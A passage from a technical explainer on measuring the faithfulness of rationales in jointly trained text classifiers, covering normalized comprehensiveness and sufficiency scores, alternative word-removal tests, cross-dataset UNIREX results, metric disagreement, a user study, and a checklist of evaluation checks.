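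This conflict could be useful. If randomly masked reviews come with their correct labels, a task model that loses confidence at every gap will have a high task loss. The model would have to distinguish a missing rationale from other missing words. But Hsia and colleagues' detector could do that too, without changing how the classifier reads full texts. Adding masked texts to joint training should therefore discourage the simplest trick, but it can't guarantee that the model relies on the rationale.

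### Normalizing for each model's limits

Comparing models by their scores can also mislead, because equally good explanations of different models can get different scores. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two models that each compute a weighted sum of four inputs. The weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second, and they explain each model perfectly. If we remove the inputs one by one, most important first, and average the four drops in output, comprehensiveness is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. The second scores higher only because it relies on fewer inputs.

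Edin and colleagues then searched for the best and worst possible orders in which to remove words from short Yelp reviews. The best order gave a comprehensiveness of about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model but about 0.8 for one BERT model. They correct for this by placing each score between the model's own limits:

normalized score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

If the lowest possible score were 0.05 for both models, a comprehensiveness of 0.25 would become 0.80 for the RoBERTa model and 0.27 for the BERT model.

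Normalizing often changed the ranking of the models, but rarely the ranking of attribution methods within one model. On SST-2, raw and normalized sufficiency rankings correlated at 0.43 across models and 0.92 across methods. Edin and colleagues recommend normalizing even when two models differ only in their random seed. They list the paper by Resck and colleagues among eleven that compare such scores across models and may need rechecking. The same concern applies to UNIREX and REFER, because every change to the losses produces a different task model.

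Normalization would expose a task model that loses the same amount of confidence whichever words are missing, because its highest and lowest possible scores would be nearly equal. But if the model loses confidence only when the extractor's chosen words are missing, deleting those words first may be close to the best possible order, which would put the normalized score close to 1. So normalization doesn't solve the problem that Hsia and colleagues demonstrated.

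Normalizing can also hide a real benefit of joint training. The faithfulness losses are supposed to make a model rely more on a few words, which raises the highest score it can reach. Dividing by the new range removes some of that gain, so both raw and normalized scores are worth reporting. Computing the limits of this range takes about ten minutes on a powerful GPU for one 512-token text, so it may only be practical for a sample of the test set.

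### Removing words in ways the training didn't use

A model trained with one way of removing words may react less when words are removed another way. If training deletes words, a test could instead replace them with the mask token or block attention to them. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) uses a gentler method that randomly sets parts of each word's vector to zero. A word with an importance score of 0.95 there keeps about 95 percent of its vector in the sufficiency test and about 5 percent in the comprehensiveness test.

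If the scores fall sharply when words are removed in a different way, the original scores depended on the removal method. *ICE* found such a drop for Llama-3.2 but not for Qwen. If the scores stay high, the evidence for faithfulness is stronger but not conclusive, because a model can learn to recognize the gaps left by several removal methods.

Rewriting the text avoids gaps. In the film review, someone could replace "superb", "warm", "funny" and "moving" with "dreadful", "cold", "humourless" and "flat". A model that relies on these words should switch to "negative", while one that relies on "harbour" should still predict "positive". Replacing "harbour" with "station" in the original review tests whether the model relies on "harbour". Writing the replacements takes time, but 100 texts are enough to estimate the share of changed predictions with a standard error of at most five percentage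 points.

### UNIREX on unfamiliar datasets

Chan and colleagues ran their SST-trained models, without further training, on five other datasets: the Yelp and Amazon reviews, Stormfront (hate speech), OffenseEval (offensive language) and SemEval2018 (irony). The table compares the task model trained on random rationales with the two-network model, which was trained either for plausibility alone or for both plausibility and faithfulness. Each cell gives comprehensiveness, then sufficiency.

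| Dataset | Random rationales | Plausibility only | Plausibility and faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST | 0.171 / 0.327 | 0.142 / 0.255 | 0.319 / 0.167 |
| Yelp | 0.127 / 0.305 | 0.138 / 0.143 | 0.265 / 0.097 |
| Amazon | 0.120 / 0.286 | 0.142 / 0.158 | 0.232 / 0.098 |
| Stormfront | 0.150 / 0.297 | 0.122 / 0.246 | 0.167 / 0.115 |
| OffenseEval | 0.101 / 0.249 | 0.112 / 0.214 | 0.140 / 0.087 |
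| SemEval2018 | 0.124 / 0.258 | 0.140 / 0.252 | 0.149 / 0.102 |

On the three unfamiliar tasks, the faithfulness losses improved sufficiency by 0.13 to 0.15. Comprehensiveness rose by at most 0.045, which is within the spread over three seeds. The models performed poorly on these tasks. The model trained on all the losses had F1 scores of 10 percent on Stormfront, 36 percent on OffenseEval and 32 percent on SemEval2018. Chan and colleagues conclude that faithfulness can carry over to new tasks even when task performance doesn't.

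The results for the model trained on random rationales weaken this conclusion. On the three unfamiliar tasks, that model kept 59 to 88 percent of its SST comprehensiveness, while the model trained on all the losses kept 44 to 52 percent. Greater sensitivity to missing words can evidently carry over to new datasets even when the rationale has no connection to the prediction. The sufficiency results are more convincing, because random rationales scored badly on sufficiency on every dataset.

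In Chan and colleagues' table, comprehensiveness always exceeds sufficiency for both the shared encoder and the two-network model, although they say that only the two-network model achieves this. More importantly, they changed the datasets but didn't report a different deletion method, so good scores could still come from a learned reaction to deletion. REFER's published results on MNLI and HANS don't rule this out either.

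### When faithfulness scores disagree

Faithfulness measures can also disagree with each other, which is another reason not to depend on one score. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of three measures (comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity) can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

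Infidelity measures how well the word scores predict the change in the model's output when the input changes. Suppose "superb" has a score of 0.3 and "warm" has 0.2. Removing both should lower the output by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.1, because "funny" and "moving" are still there, the squared error is 0.16. Infidelity is the average of such errors over many changes, and lower is better. It would be a poor measure for an extractor trained on human highlights, because that extractor's scores are the probabilities that people would mark each word, not predictions of how much the output will change.

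Shanklin and colleagues argue that the term "faithfulness" leaves several choices open, including what an explanation is meant to show about the model, and that the explanation's intended use should help settle them. For example, a content moderator who needs to see every offensive phrase in a post needs a rationale with high comprehensiveness, while someone who only wants enough evidence to justify the label can put more weight on sufficiency.

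*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also suggests that no single metric is enough for every task and application. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), which compares explanations of the same model in different languages, warns against interpreting sufficiency on its own. If sufficiency improves while comprehensiveness falls, the selected words may summarize the text well without being the words the prediction depended on. An extractor that imitates human highlights could produce the same pattern.

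Researchers still use the standard scores to compare models. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency to study how removing attention layers affects explanations. Edin and colleagues recommend normalizing the scores for this kind of comparison. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) proposes a sanity check that scores explanations of models whose training data shouldn't link any word or position to a label. A method that consistently favours certain words or positions in such models should also score badly on faithfulness.

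### When agreement with highlights misleads people

Agreement scores also need checking, because they don't take the model's prediction into account. The table gives more results from Chan and colleagues' user study, in which five annotators guessed the predicted labels of 50 SST reviews and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Each method highlighted as many words as the human highlights contained.

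| Highlighted words | Correct guesses | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92.0% | 3.02 |
| Human highlights | 81.2% | 2.88 |
| UNIREX, two networks (DLM-FP) | 83.6% | 2.77 |
| SGT+P | 80.8% | 2.34 |
| UNIREX, integrated gradients (AA-FP) | 72.0% | 2.00 |
| A2R+P | 41.2% | 2.83 |

A2R+P's selector chose text that closely matched human highlights whatever label its predictor gave, so its rationales often led people to the wrong guess. People guessed wrong most often with A2R+P's rationales, yet they were more confident with them than with any other model's.

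Annotators' answers matched the model's predictions only 41.2 percent of the time, which is too low for ordinary prediction errors to explain. When annotators saw human highlights or no highlights, they recognized a review's correct label 81 to 92 percent of the time. If they did as well here, A2R+P was right on only about 36 to 40 percent of these reviews. Its accuracy on the full test set is 81 percent, and a random sample of 50 reviews would almost never fall that far below it. A predictor that ignored the text could easily produce such a result, so the study may have used a failed training run.

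Chan and colleagues scored guesses made without highlights, and those made with human highlights, against the review's correct label rather than a model's prediction, so the 92.0 percent without highlights is not a fair baseline for the models. An SST model with 94 percent accuracy would match the guesses made without highlights about 87 percent of the time, assuming the model and the annotators made unrelated mistakes. DLM-FP's 83.6 percent is below that, so it is no evidence that its rationales helped people predict the model.

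Human highlights lowered the share of correct guesses by 11 points compared with showing none. Chan and colleagues attribute the imperfect result to the difference between correct and predicted labels, but they scored these guesses against the correct label, so that can't be the reason. DLM-FP's 2.4-point lead over human highlights is only six of 250 guesses.

Annotators also agreed poorly with each other. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25 for the guesses, 0.13 for confidence and 0.16 for the ratings of how well the rationale fitted the prediction. The study is strong enough to show that something was wrong with A2R+P, but not to rank methods with similar results.

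### Checks to run

These checks cover the main ways in which a jointly trained model can get misleading scores:

- Delete the same number of random words and compare the fall in confidence with the fall after deleting the rationale. If the two are similar, the model is reacting to missing words in general.
- Repeat the deletion tests with a method not used in training. A large drop in the scores means that they depend on one kind of gap.
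- Rewrite the highlighted words in about 100 texts so that they support another label, without leaving gaps. If the predictions rarely change, the model doesn't rely on those words in ordinary texts.
- Report normalized scores alongside raw ones when comparing models. This shows when a difference comes from the models' limits instead of the quality of the rationales.
- Read comprehensiveness and sufficiency together. Good sufficiency with low comprehensiveness can mean that the rationale summarizes the text but leaves out other evidence the model could use.
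- Calculate agreement with human highlights separately for correct and incorrect predictions. High agreement on incorrect ones can mean that the extractor is marking evidence for a label the model didn't predict.
- Ask people to guess the model's prediction with and without the rationale, score both against that prediction, and include plenty of the model's mistakes. If the rationale doesn't improve their guesses, it isn't helping them understand the model, however convincing it looks.
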